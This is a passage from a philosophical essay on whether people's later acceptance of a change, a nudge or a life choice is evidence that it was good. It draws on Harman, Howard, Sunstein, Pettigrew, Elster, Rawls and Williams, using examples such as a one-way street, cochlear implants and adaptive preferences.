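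Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, draws a similar distinction for nudges, which steer people's choices without taking any options away. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler had proposed that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgment. Sunstein describes a woman named Mary who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited coverage and prefers it to the alternatives. If she were automatically enrolled in an expensive plan with better coverage instead, she would be just as happy with that one. She would agree that she was better off with either plan, so the people designing the system cannot use her judgment to decide which one to give her.

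Sunstein argues that the test is still useful because it rules some options out. In another example, an employer redesigns its cafeteria so that salads are the easiest thing to reach. Gretchen, who used to enjoy high-calorie meals, now chooses salad and enjoys it. If she had disliked the salad, the redesign would have failed the test. Mary's satisfaction likewise suggests that her plan is not terrible for her, though it is no reason to prefer that plan to the other.

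When both options pass, Sunstein suggests choosing between them by studying people's welfare directly or by looking at what informed people actively choose. Welfare data can differ between two options that people like equally, as accident figures can for the street. Relying on active choosers is riskier, because people who actively choose a health plan may have different medical needs from those who keep the one they were given.

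### If acceptance helps to make a change good

All of these calculations treat acceptance as evidence about something else, such as whether a street is safe or convenient. Some philosophers think people's attitudes to their lives are part of what makes those lives go well. If so, acceptance could help make a change good, so we could not dismiss it just because it is poor evidence.

In a modest version of this view, acceptance is a condition a change must meet. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote about parents) held that people benefit from something in their lives only if they endorse it. If people would accept either of two opposite changes, both could meet this condition, and we would have to choose between them on other grounds. Dworkin also had to decide which endorsements count when a paternalistic intervention has helped to produce them. *Liberalism and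 Paternalism* (2009) argues that the limits he set were arbitrary.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, goes further and lets people's later values contribute directly to how good a choice is for them. Pettigrew thinks that when people make a decision that will change their values, they are deciding on behalf of their past and future selves as well as their present one, so they should take a weighted average of how much each self values the outcome.

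Pettigrew supposes that someone deciding whether to adopt a child gives three-quarters of the weight to their present self and one-quarter to their future self. The person now values a child-free life at 12 and life as a parent at 8, but after adopting would value life as a parent at 128. Life as a parent then scores (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38. The child-free life scores 12, because someone who does not adopt will go on valuing it at 12. Adopting scores higher even though the person would currently rather not do it, and the result would be the same as long as the future self got more than a thirtieth of the weight.

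But on Pettigrew's view, being glad afterwards is not enough. In a second example, the person currently values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. After adopting, this person would value parenthood at only 12, but would value the child-free life even less, at 8. The person therefore wants to adopt and would be glad to have done so. Yet adopting scores (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99, while remaining child-free scores 120. The scores depend on how highly people value the life they are living, and asking whether they would prefer another one does not measure this. A poll could therefore show that most residents of the northbound street prefer it to the alternative, but miss that they are unhappy with both.

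Pettigrew does not use later values as evidence, so the symmetry objection cannot refute this view by showing that acceptance is weak evidence. But two-way acceptance makes it hard to justify one option over the other. Suppose that, before the change, a resident values a northbound street at 10 and a southbound street at 8, but would value either at 40 after living with it. With Pettigrew's weights, northbound scores 17.5 and southbound scores 16. The later value adds 10 points to each score, so the difference between them comes entirely from the resident's initial values.

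Later acceptance does support replacing the old two-way street with either one-way scheme if the resident has always valued the two-way street at 12 and would have continued to do so. The resident preferred the two-way street when the council made its decision, but would come to value either one-way scheme above 12. The symmetry objection does not rebut this support for change.

A critic can still object that this lets the council justify itself too easily, since it could improve the score of almost any scheme by getting people to love it. Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but this would not exclude a harmless enthusiasm for one-way streets that the council's advertising had created. Sunstein is also uneasy about nudges that pass the test by changing what people want, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated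 hero comes to love Big Brother.

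## Choices a person would be glad of either way

We can only estimate whether residents would have accepted a southbound street, but for some personal choices it is easy to predict that a person would accept either outcome. Most parents love their children and would not exchange them for others. Someone deciding whether to have a child this year or in ten years can therefore expect to be glad of either decision. Philosophers have used cases like this to ask what we can learn from later acceptance when we know in advance that it will come.

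### Harman's puzzle

Harman begins with an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realized that if she worked, she would be glad the next day that she had, and concluded that she should work. This seems sensible, and people reason the same way about larger decisions, such as whether to take a well-paid job with eighty-hour weeks or a lower-paid one that leaves time for their family.

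Harman calls a person glad of a choice if, all things considered, they prefer what happened to what would have happened otherwise. They need not feel happy about it. In the street example, the resident who would vote against changing the street back is glad in this sense.

The same reasoning gives much less plausible results in other cases. Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. Having one now would make a good education much harder to get, and she would be a better mother later. But if she has the baby, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. Few people would conclude that she should have a baby now.

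Harman's other main example is a couple whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. They can choose a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve and would let Stevie understand speech. Without it, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult whose friendships and character owe a great deal to his deafness. The couple have deaf friends who don't wish they had been cured as babies, and the friends' parents don't wish it either. The couple can therefore expect to be glad if they decide against the implant, but Harman thinks they should choose it anyway.

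Harman sets aside cases where the later gladness would be confused, such as a drug that makes people delighted with terrible decisions, or an expedition on which misleading evidence will convince the explorer that they have made a great discovery. The young mother and the parents of a deaf adult understand their situations perfectly well, and their gladness is reasonable. Confusion therefore cannot explain why expected gladness supports finishing the paper but not having the baby.

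Harman acknowledges that her view of Stevie's case is controversial. She believes that deafness limits a person's life in important ways and that the distinctive experiences of deaf culture do not make up for this. Howard disagrees, arguing that even if deafness closes off some possibilities, the ones that remain or open up may be just as good. Many members of the Deaf community agree. Many also object to the word "cure", because they do not think deafness needs one and because an implant does not make a deaf person hearing. Several philosophers, including Elizabeth Barnes, have argued that at least some disabilities are differences and not inherently worse ways of living.

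Most of Harman's argument does not depend on this premise. She needs only the weaker claim that Stevie's parents are not required to prefer leaving him deaf, and the fourteen-year-old's case does not involve deafness. But she also concludes that people can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about, and that conclusion does depend on the disputed premise. The fourteen-year-old's case cannot establish it, because her decision was better in at least one way she should care about, namely that her child exists as a result.

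### Why a later preference need not guide an earlier choice

Harman suggests that the reasoning looks convincing because of an unstated principle, which she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later prefer it, that this later preference will be reasonable, and that she will be no worse placed then to know the facts or judge what matters. The principle applies only to someone who has already settled on an option, because until then she cannot predict which choice she will be glad of.

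A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. If we know that tomorrow we will reasonably be 80% confident of something, and will be at least as well informed as we are today, we should arguably be 80% confident already. Our future self is like an expert whose opinion we have heard early. The principle makes sense because we aim at the truth in forming beliefs, and the truth about a given question will be the same tomorrow as it is today.

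Reasonable preferences can change, however, because we come to love new people, and the people we love change. The parents of a deaf twenty-year-old love a particular adult whose personality has developed through a deaf life, so it is reasonable for them to prefer that life. The parents of a deaf baby already know as much about deafness as they will in twenty years, but they do not yet have the love that will later justify this preference. Similarly, it would be odd to hope for a terrible experience later this year, even if we knew we would afterwards value the person it had made us.

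Someone might defend the principle by arguing that the later preference is unreasonable, because parents should wish for whatever would have been better. Harman thinks this rests on a misunderstanding of love. The young mother can admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much, without wishing away the child she has.

This also affects how we should treat testimony from people who have lived with a decision. Some deaf adults argue that nobody should cure deaf babies, because they themselves are glad nobody cured them, their preference is reasonable, and their case is typical. Harman accepts that the preference is reasonable now but denies that their parents should have shared it when choosing. She argues that we can value deaf adults as they are and still choose differently for a baby. She makes a parallel argument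 about people who are glad that their parents decided against an abortion. Researchers have measured how women feel after either outcome of that decision.

### What two-way gladness leaves unexplained

Harman also considers the symmetry objection. Suppose the fourteen-year-old waits and has a son, Tommy, in her twenties. She will be glad she waited, because otherwise Tommy would not exist. If she could infer what she should do from what she will be glad she did, she could conclude both that she should have a baby now and that she should not. At least one of these conclusions must be false, so the reasoning must sometimes fail.

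But pointing out that the girl would be glad either way does not explain why her argument fails, and she could avoid the objection by weakening her conclusion. She could say only that having a baby now would be *reasonable* because she would be glad of it. She could say the same about waiting, and the two claims are compatible. Yet Harman thinks it would still be unreasonable for her to have a baby at fourteen. The explanation from love, unlike this objection, shows why the weaker argument is also mistaken.

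In the street example, the residents' acceptance can still be evidence that both schemes are tolerable, even if they would accept either direction, provided that they would probably have rejected an intolerable one. The young mother's gladness isn't evidence even of that. She is glad because she loves her child, and she would almost certainly love the child whether or not the decision was sensible. Her false acceptance rate is therefore close to 1. We can estimate it, as we couldn't for the residents, because we know why she is glad. Knowing only that she would also have been glad to wait would not have been enough.

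When a person would be glad of either choice, comparing how glad each would make them doesn't reliably show which is better. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she decides against it, she will be mildly glad of her prudence. If she has the child, she will find it unbearable to think of the child not existing. She would be more glad after the worse decision, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence does. A survey that measured how strongly people approve could be misleading for the same reason.

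Harman does not conclude that we should ignore future gladness. On the evening of the paper, things really would go better if she worked. That fact explains both why she should work and why she would be glad of it, so her gladness is a good sign of what she should do. She thinks this is the usual situation, and that expected gladness is therefore normally a reason to believe we should do something. But other facts can defeat this reason. Her list, which she describes as partial, includes cases in which the gladness would

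- be unreasonable
- result from misleading evidence
- arise from love for someone or attachment to them
- arise because the person could not identify with who they would otherwise have become.

Relying on the gladness is bad reasoning if the person knows that one of these facts applies, but someone who has no idea may be reasoning well and just be unlucky.

The last two items will seldom matter for a one-way street, because it rarely gives residents anyone new to love. They matter more for policies that shape whole lives, such as rules on adoption or on the language schools teach in. Adults who grew up under such a policy may be glad of it because it helped make them who they are.

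### Howard's two branches

Howard considers decisions that people make for others, particularly for their children. Such decisions often cannot wait until the child is able to give an opinion. Doctors generally think cochlear implants work best before the age of three, for example. Nine out of ten deaf children have hearing parents, who may struggle to imagine a deaf life, but they can ask deaf adults and implant users how they feel. The parents can then predict their child's attitude without fully understanding the reasons for it.

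Howard asks whether such a prediction can show that a decision is a morally permissible way to treat the child, which is different from showing that it is best. She imagines a deaf single mother who thinks her son might benefit most from an implant. Experts advise raising children with implants in spoken language, but the mother has cultural and economic reasons to use only sign language at home. It seems reasonable for her to decide against the implant even if it would have benefited him more.

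Howard thinks Harman's defeaters exclude too much. Piano lessons and camping trips can also shape a child's character and values, so parents could no longer justify them by saying the child will be glad later. Howard also thinks the problem arises in more cases than Harman's list covers. Suppose the alternative to working on the paper is an evening with an old friend. Neither choice will transform the writer, yet she would be glad of either. In the original example, expected gladness seemed decisive only because we assumed she would regret going to the film.

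Howard thinks the mistake is to look at only one option, and that the prediction that someone will be glad of it is not, on its own, even a defeasible reason to choose it. This seems too strong as a claim about evidence. Residents' acceptance of the northbound street was weak evidence for it as long as they might have rejected a southbound one. Similarly, if the writer has not thought about how she would feel after seeing her friend, expecting to be glad she worked can count slightly in favour of working. Howard is right that this expectation may count for nothing once she has thought about how she would feel after seeing her friend.

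Her most striking example comes from the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old clown from the Fratellini circus family explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. He said that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and that some people would now disapprove of this. If a child's later gratitude were enough to justify a decision, the father could have justified breaking his son's legs by correctly predicting that the son would thank him.

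Howard points out that if the father had left the boy's legs alone, the son would have been glad of that too, so the mere fact that he would be glad doesn't favor either choice. Howard therefore looks at how the gladness would arise. Breaking the boy's legs would sharply reduce what he could do with his life, so the father has reason to suspect that his son's gratitude would be an adaptive preference, a way of coping with the options he had left. The father has no such reason to distrust the gladness of a son with healthy legs. The son's expected attitudes therefore support leaving his legs alone, and Howard reaches this result without asking in which life the son would be *more* glad.

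Some people would be glad of neither option. Milo, the boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth*, wants to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. His parents could predict that he will regret going and also regret staying at home. His dislike of school therefore doesn't show that he should stay at home, and his parents may have other reasons to send him.

Howard expects that Stevie would reasonably be glad with or without an implant. His mother can reasonably deny that growing up with sign language would leave him with fewer worthwhile options, even if some goals would be harder to reach. She therefore does not have to distrust the gladness he would feel without an implant, in the way the clown's father should distrust his child's. She also has no reason to distrust the gladness he would feel with one, so his expected attitudes cannot settle which to choose.

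| Decision | Attitude if it is made | Attitude if it is not | What the attitudes support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the paper instead of seeing a film | Glad | Regret | Working |
| Working on the paper instead of seeing a friend | Glad | Glad | Neither |
| Breaking the clown's legs | Glad, perhaps only as a way of coping | Glad | Leaving his legs alone |
| Sending Milo to school | Regret | Regret | Neither |
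| Deciding against an implant for Stevie | Glad | Glad | Neither |

Howard replaces the one-branch argument with a rule called Predictive Glad/Conjectured Regret. A decision is justified if we can reasonably predict that the person it affects will reasonably be glad of it, and reasonably conjecture that the same person would reasonably have regretted the alternative. The rule also covers decisions people make for themselves. It handles the choice between the paper and the film, but Howard notes that it doesn't handle the clown's case, because the son would regret neither outcome. That case depends instead on her reason for distrusting one of the two attitudes.

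Howard warns that Stevie's mother could still make the wrong choice. Some Deaf advocates accept that he would reasonably be glad of either decision and still think that choosing an implant at such a young age would be a mistake. They argue that it would harm his welfare and that offering implants by default is disrespectful to deaf people. Harman, who thinks that the parents should choose the implant, could agree with these advocates about every attitude Stevie would have. If he would be glad of either choice, his mother must therefore decide on other grounds, because one option may still be better.

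### Can regret mislead too?

Harman considers a principle much like Howard's rule, under which a person should do something if she would be glad to have done it and would regret not doing it. None of her examples counts against this principle, because it does not apply when someone would be glad either way. But she worries that regret might mislead us as gladness can. If love can make it reasonable to prefer the worse outcome, perhaps some kind of aversion can make it reasonable to regret the better one.

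Harman considers torture as a possible example, since it might seem so horrible that a person could reasonably regret a right decision that led to it. But it is hard to say when such a decision would clearly be best for the person who made it. If it was the only way to save her child's life, she could hardly wish she had chosen otherwise. Harman leaves open whether reasonable aversions of this kind exist. If they do, there could be a case in which a person should do something, would reasonably regret doing it, and would reasonably have been glad if she hadn't. Following the principle would then lead to the wrong choice.

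Howard says that Harman rejects the principle, which overstates Harman's position. Howard replies that attachments do not disqualify a preference as long as we compare both branches, so aversions should not disqualify one either. This is a fair answer if we want to know which decisions respect a person's actual concerns. It is less helpful if we want to know which decision was better, because regret that would arise regardless of a decision's merits is no more informative than gladness that would.

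Pettigrew's second adoption case may also be a counterexample, and it does not involve aversion. The person would be glad to have adopted but would value life far less than before, whereas without adopting they would slightly regret being child-free. Howard's rule supports adoption, but Pettigrew thinks it would surely be better to live with a slight regret than with a life one values very little.

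Pettigrew uses this case against a different test, but it has the structure Harman was looking for. The person would prefer parenthood whether or not they adopted, yet adopting is the worse choice because it would make them value both lives much less, with parenthood still slightly ahead. A defender of the rule could reply that we cannot compare how highly someone values their life before and after such a change. But then we could not say that the person who adopts is worse off, which is hard to believe when the drop in value is so large.

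### When people would thank the government for either nudge

The same problem arises in law and policy. Under Sunstein and Thaler's test, nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein distinguishes three groups of cases, and the symmetry objection affects them very differently.

Some nudges help people get what they already know they want. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medicine, so his doctor texts him reminders. Edna, a professor, has long meant to join her university's pension plan and is pleased when the university enrols her automatically. Other nudges help people who struggle with self-control. Ted wants to stop smoking and finally manages it when the government requires disturbing pictures on cigarette packets. All three are glad of the nudge, and probably none would have welcomed its opposite, such as a change that made Luke more forgetful.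 Their gladness is therefore good evidence that the nudges helped them.

Sunstein thinks self-control problems are common. In a preliminary online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had such a problem. In a reply to Sunstein, the economist Robert Sugden (2017) objected that the question covered any self-control problem, large or small, in any part of life. The question also opened with the statement that many people believe they have one, which is itself a nudge.

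Cases are difficult when people would be content with the result of either of two opposing nudges. Mary, who would be happy with whichever health plan she got by default, is one example. Another is Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it and emphasizes what he could lose by refusing, so he agrees. If the doctor had advised against it and emphasized what he could lose by going ahead, he would have refused. As Sunstein describes him, Thomas would believe he was better off either way. The doctor therefore cannot use Thomas's judgment to decide which advice to give, even though having the operation and refusing it could have very different effects on his health.

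Sugden doubts that Thomas would stay content. Suppose he agrees to the operation, but shortly before it he reads a medical website that emphasizes the risks. He may now wish he had refused. The doctor's framing changed what Thomas was thinking about when he decided, and a different framing can change it again. In that case, whether he is glad or sorry depends on what he last read, and a researcher who surveyed him only once in each branch could mistake this for two-way acceptance.

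If his judgment varies like this, we have to decide which version of it counts. According to Sugden, Thaler and Sunstein need to assume that people have underlying preferences that they would reveal if they were fully informed and free from psychological biases, and psychology gives us no grounds for assuming this. Hausman (2022) argues in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that these "purified" preferences cannot be the standard if, as behavioural economists have found, people do not have a stable ranking of their options. Sunstein replies that in many ordinary cases people do have earlier preferences, which bias or ignorance prevents them from satisfying. That is plausible for Luke and Edna, but it does not apply to Thomas, who had no clear preference to begin with.

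### Transformative experiences

Thomas's values may stay much the same whichever advice he follows. The philosopher L. A. Paul is interested in choices that change a person's values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a transformative experience teaches a person what something is like, which they could learn only by going through it, and alters central features of who they are, such as their core preferences and goals. Falling in love for the first time is an example.

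Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, illustrates the problem with an imaginary one-time offer to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. You would gain immortality and great strength. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell you that it is amazing. Experience is usually a reason to take someone's opinion seriously, but you have no equally well-informed friends who stayed human to compare them with. They might be enthusiastic because life as a vampire is wonderful or because becoming a vampire changes what people enjoy.

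In a book on the subject, Paul argues more generally that we can make such choices rationally only if we value discovering what the new life is like, whether or not that life turns out to be good, as Bykvist (2015) explains in the review *Transformative Experience*. If Paul is right, the vampires' gladness matters less to the choice than it first appears.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) apply these ideas to law and argue that the "as judged by themselves" criterion is indeterminate for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with their choices either way. Pettigrew, who discusses an earlier version of their argument, imagines a government nudging the person in the first adoption case to adopt. This person would rather remain child-free but would be glad to have adopted. The nudge meets the criterion, yet the government has steered the person towards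 something they did not want, knowing that this would make them want it.

We could require the person's approval both before and after the nudge. This would block the nudge in the first case, but Pettigrew rejects this test because it would allow a nudge towards adoption in the second. Pettigrew still requires approval at both times, but bases it on weighted averages of the person's values at different times. A nudge is legitimate only if these averages favour it both before and after. The nudge in the first case could then be legitimate if the person gave their future self enough weight.

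That makes the test hard for a government to apply, since it would have to know how much weight each person gives to their future self, and many people have never decided this. If someone hasn't decided, but would have chosen weights that favoured staying child-free, Pettigrew thinks the government should not nudge them towards parenthood, however glad they would be later. Allowing such nudges would let the government shape its citizens' goals, much as party propaganda in schools would. Pettigrew adds that we should ask people whether they are glad someone *nudged* them, because a person can be happy with a decision and still resent the interference.

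Paul and Sunstein suggest that measures of welfare might settle which choice is better when a person would be glad of either, although they see serious questions about incommensurability, the possibility that two lives contain goods we cannot compare on a common scale. Sometimes the comparison seems easy. In an example that Pettigrew adapts from Harman, Deborah wants to have a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She would love either child and be glad of either decision, but waiting is clearly better on a measure that counts years of healthy life. The two children would be different people, so this comparison of their lives does not show that waiting benefits any particular child.

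A welfare measure is less useful if it depends on the same changes in attitude that created the tie. Asking new parents how satisfied they are with life, for example, may partly repeat the question of whether they are glad to have children. More objective measures avoid this problem, but someone has to choose which ones to use. In Stevie's case, Howard points out that medical researchers often judge implants by how fluently children speak. Deaf advocates would judge them by whether children gain access to language at all, spoken or signed. If early surgery improved a child's speech but kept the child from learning to sign, surgery could score better on the first measure and waiting could score better on the second.

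## When the cause of acceptance discredits it

In the clown's case, Howard distrusted the son's gratitude because of what would have caused it. Critics often make a similar complaint about public policy, for example that residents like the northbound street only because the council made them live with it. Their complaint is that the change produced its own acceptance. This is easy to confuse with the symmetry objection, which is that people would also have accepted the opposite change, but either can be true without the other.

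Suppose a driver opposed the northbound scheme because she expected a ten-minute detour. After a year she knows the detour takes two minutes, and she approves. The change caused her approval, since she would never have timed the detour otherwise. But she would have hated a southbound street, which would have sent lorries past her children's school. Her neighbour has no car, and he told the council before it decided that either direction would suit him. He accepts the northbound street and would have accepted a southbound one, but the change did not cause his attitude, because he already had it.

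| | Would accept only this change | Would accept either change |
|---|---|---|
| The change produced the acceptance | The driver who found that the detour was short | A patient whose doctor could have made her believe either of two doctrines |
| The acceptance does not depend on the change | A florist who always wanted northbound traffic because it lets vans unload at her door | The neighbour without a car |

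The driver's approval is better evidence for the northbound street than her neighbour's, even though the street caused her approval and not his. She learned something she could have found out only by living with the scheme, and what she learned could have counted against it.

The likelihood ratio shows why the cause of an attitude need not discredit it. Suppose a year's experience wins over 70% of opponents if a scheme is good and 10% if it is bad. The scheme caused all of these conversions, yet each is seven times as likely if the scheme is good. Now suppose the council puts a drug in the water that wins over 95% of opponents whether the scheme is good or bad. The ratio is then 1, so their approval is no evidence of whether the scheme is good.

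The cause of acceptance can also matter when the symmetry objection fails. If the drug made people fond of northbound streets but didn't affect their view of southbound ones, residents might have rejected a southbound street. Their acceptance of the northbound one would still be no evidence for it, because the drug would have made them accept even a terrible scheme. A critic who asked only about the opposite change would miss this problem, so we also need to know how the acceptance came about.

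### Rawls's psychiatrist

The political philosopher John Rawls gave an example in which a treatment clearly causes the patient to accept it. As Howard retells it, a psychiatrist is deciding whether to give a patient something like shock therapy, which will make her abandon one philosophical belief for another. Afterwards she will sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thinks her later endorsement has no bearing on whether the psychiatrist may go ahead.

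Howard explains the difficulty by imagining that we question the psychiatrist. When we ask why the treatment is permissible, the psychiatrist answers that the patient will be glad of it. When we ask why she will be glad, he answers that it will be because she has had the treatment. He has told us what will cause her gladness but has not given us a reason to treat her.

Rawls's own version, in *A Theory of Justice*, is closer to the symmetry objection. He imagines two people with different religious or philosophical beliefs and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's view against their wishes. Both would then hold their new beliefs conscientiously. If the two beliefs contradict each other, at least one person would be sincerely endorsing something false, so their endorsement could not show which belief was true. Rawls's conclusion does not depend on this, because his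 point is about liberty. He would presumably object just as much to a treatment that replaced a false belief with a true one.

Howard thinks Rawls reaches his conclusion too quickly. All our values have causes, such as upbringing, friendships and physical abilities. Parents influence their children's values without asking permission, and few people object to education on that ground. For Howard, whether the patient's acceptance justifies anything depends on how the treatment leads to it. Acceptance that the psychiatrist simply implants justifies nothing. But the patient's values might develop over the years after the treatment, so that she can defend her new outlook with reasons that do not mention the treatment.

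That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a cause is enough to discredit an attitude. But we can't quite use it to identify which causes are harmless, because people can usually find reasons for what they already believe. A patient turned into a utilitarian by shock therapy would soon read utilitarian philosophers and find them convincing. Both people in Rawls's original example could probably defend their new beliefs fluently.

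Howard's example of piano lessons suggests a better test, which is whether a treatment sometimes fails to produce gratitude. Lessons let a child find out whether she enjoys playing, and plenty of children find out that they don't. Because lessons often fail to produce gratitude, an adult's gratitude for them is evidence of how the lessons went. If a treatment always produced gratitude, we couldn't learn anything from that gratitude about how the treatment went.

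### Preferences that shrink to fit

Most policies work less dramatically than shock therapy. They take some options away, and people stop wanting what they can no longer have. The social theorist Jon Elster, who made this process famous, begins *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's desires adjust to what he can get without his intending it, and this spares him the frustration of wanting the grapes.

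Elster uses adaptive preferences to argue against utilitarians who hold that we should satisfy people's desires, and his argument includes both complaints from the start of this section. If people's preferences adapted without limit, which is the most extreme form of two-way acceptance, whatever we did would satisfy them, so we could not use their satisfaction to decide what to do. Elster also finds it intuitively wrong to give full weight to a preference that people have only because their options were so poor.

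He illustrates both points with the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that people in the old rural society would have preferred it to an industrial one. Once they lived in the industrial society, they preferred it to the old one, but they would have liked a fairer industrial society even more. Because people in each society prefer it to the other, a utilitarian who looks only at these rankings can recommend neither. A utilitarian who adds up how satisfied people are might have to recommend the old society, because wants may have risen faster than wages and left people more frustrated than before.

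Elster rejects that recommendation. The industrial workers were frustrated because they wanted something they could not have, which he takes as evidence that they had stopped adjusting their wants to their circumstances. He thinks this gain in autonomy can outweigh a loss of satisfaction. An opinion survey could look for the same sign. Residents who accept the northbound street but say they would prefer a pedestrian zone have evidently not adjusted their wishes to whatever the council offers. We have more reason to suspect such an adjustment in residents who think the street could not be better, although they may have come to that view independently.

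Elster also tentatively suggests that when the available options change, someone who strictly prefers one thing to another may become indifferent between the two, but should not come to prefer the second. In his example, a free person would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Inside the camp, where freedom is no longer available, the person comes to rank being a guard above being free. Elster takes such a reversal, which goes beyond making the best of things, as a mark of a preference that is not autonomous.

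The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin points out in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (1991) that this condition does not fit Elster's own main case, because the industrial workers reversed their ranking of the old society and the new one. The condition therefore counts against the preferences that Elster admires for their independence. Mongin also doubts that people can always rank the options the test requires. Villagers before the Industrial Revolution would have needed an opinion about factory towns, which they would have had to imagine in advance. This is less of a problem for residents of a two-way street, who can picture a one-way street.

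The condition would also flag the driver who opposed the northbound street and now prefers it only because she timed her journey. Elster treats learning separately, holding that it is irreversible, whereas an adaptive preference should disappear when the options change back. If the council restored two-way traffic, a resident who had merely adapted would soon prefer it again, but one who had learned something would still prefer the northbound street.

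But as Mongin observes, habit is hard to reverse too, and from the outside it looks like learning. If a farmer works in the city for some years and then returns to the countryside out of nostalgia, we can't tell from his choice alone whether he is "an addict or an informed individual". So if residents resist a return to two-way traffic, we can rule out the simplest kind of adaptation, but we would still have to ask what they had learned.

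The philosopher Ben Colburn offers a different account of what is wrong with the fox. Elster had described the fox's change of heart as causal and unconscious, and contrasted it with the deliberate reshaping of desires that the Stoics advised. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, replies that deliberate changes also have causes, and that many unconscious changes, such as becoming hungry, are harmless.

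Colburn argues that the problem is covert influence, which has to stay hidden from the person because it would no longer explain their attitude if they knew about it. In an example he takes from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience starts wanting ice cream. A viewer who finds out may discover other reasons to want some, or may come to see the desire as an alien craving. Either way, the hidden pictures no longer explain a preference that the viewer sincerely regards as their own. Similarly, the fox cannot keep believing that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because he cannot reach them.

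This account suggests an experiment that a council could run. Suppose residents say they like the northbound street because it is quieter, but noise readings have not changed. The council could show them the readings and ask again. If their approval falls sharply, it depended on their belief that the street was quieter. If they still approve and mention the parking instead, they have a reason that doesn't depend on the noise, though they may have thought of it only when asked again.

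Colburn and Elster are concerned with autonomy, but an autonomous attitude can still be useless as evidence. Suppose a resident has read the Stoics and resolved to make peace with whatever the council does. Her attitude isn't covert, and both writers would regard it as her own. But she would have made peace with a southbound street too, so her contentment can't help us choose between the two directions.

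### When power produces its own support

Governments can produce approval in more ways than most psychiatrists can, because they run schools and broadcasters. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that a state must offer each of its subjects an acceptable justification of its power, since otherwise it merely dominates them. He saw that a state might meet this demand by training people to accept whatever justification it gave. His critical theory principle therefore discounts acceptance "produced by the coercive power" that needs justifying.

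In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, political theorist Ugur Aytac (2022) reads the principle as a ban on circular reasoning. Aytac describes people who believe that their system is just because their instructors said so, and who trust the instructors because the system gave them their authority. Each belief rests on the other, and nothing else supports either. According to Williams, people who discover that somebody's power is the *only* reason they accept a moral claim no longer have any reason to accept it. This does not apply to people who first heard a claim from the authorities and later found good reasons for it.

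To apply the principle, we have to separate the effect of power from other reasons people might have accepted their rulers. Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, reads Williams as asking whether people would still have accepted their rulers without being subjected to force by them. Newey doubts that this question has a clear answer. Suppose a state indoctrinated a citizen at school. Otherwise, she might have rejected the state, or she might have supported it anyway, perhaps because her parents did. We could pick the scenario most like the real world, but we would have to decide which similarities count. Newey expects people to decide this according to their politics.

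Specifying the opposite change raises a similar problem for the symmetry objection. But to apply the symmetry test, we consider what people would think if an equally strong power had worked for the other side, whereas Williams's principle, on Newey's reading, requires us to consider what they would think without the power. We may know very little about what citizens would believe with no state schools, yet have a fair idea that the same schools could have produced equally loyal citizens for a rival regime.

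Newey's further objection applies to both questions. Schools also use compulsion to teach Boyle's Law, which says that at a constant temperature the pressure of a gas rises as its volume shrinks. Most pupils would not believe the law if nobody had made them attend the lesson, but that does not make it doubtful or accepting it a mistake. Newey therefore asks why compulsory schooling should discredit people's acceptance of their government.

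Most pupils would probably have believed a teacher who told them that the pressure of a gas falls when it is compressed, so asking about the opposite lesson does not immediately help. But schools could not have gone on teaching the reverse of Boyle's Law for long, because anyone with a bicycle pump can feel that it is wrong, and boilers designed by engineers who relied on it would have exploded. Pupils may believe whatever they are told, but the people who write the textbooks have to check it against experiments. A government will tend to teach that it is legitimate whether or not it is, so its pupils' loyalty is poor evidence of its legitimacy unless they have had some chance to check what they were told.

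Aytac's own criticism concerns people whom the state does not coerce. Psychologists who study social identity have found that people favour their own group even when the basis for the grouping is trivial. In experiments that Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel published in 1973, dividing schoolboys at random was enough. Presumably each boy would have favoured the other group if chance had put him there. Similarly, a government might harass an unpopular minority and gain the support of a majority that sees this as standing up for people like them. Williams's principle discounts this support because the government's coercive power produced it, even though the government has not coerced the majority. Aytac concludes that these supporters are biased, not dominated, and that the principle needs narrowing if its purpose is to detect domination.

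This is persuasive as a point about domination, but it does not make the majority's support good evidence. People who would support their own side whichever side it was cannot tell us much about whether the government is just. Aytac separates how a state treats people from whether their beliefs are warranted, so later acceptance can be unwarranted even where nobody has a complaint about their treatment.

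### When a law changes what people value

Even without schools or propaganda, a law can win support merely by giving people something. *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law* (Sunstein, 1993) applies this point to pollution, starting from a result by the economist Ronald Coase. Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the final level of pollution will be the same whether the law gives factories a right to pollute or gives their neighbours a right to clean air, because whoever values the right more will end up with it. Sunstein objects that this assumes people's preferences are fixed. People tend to value a right more if the law gave it to them than if the law gave it to someone else.

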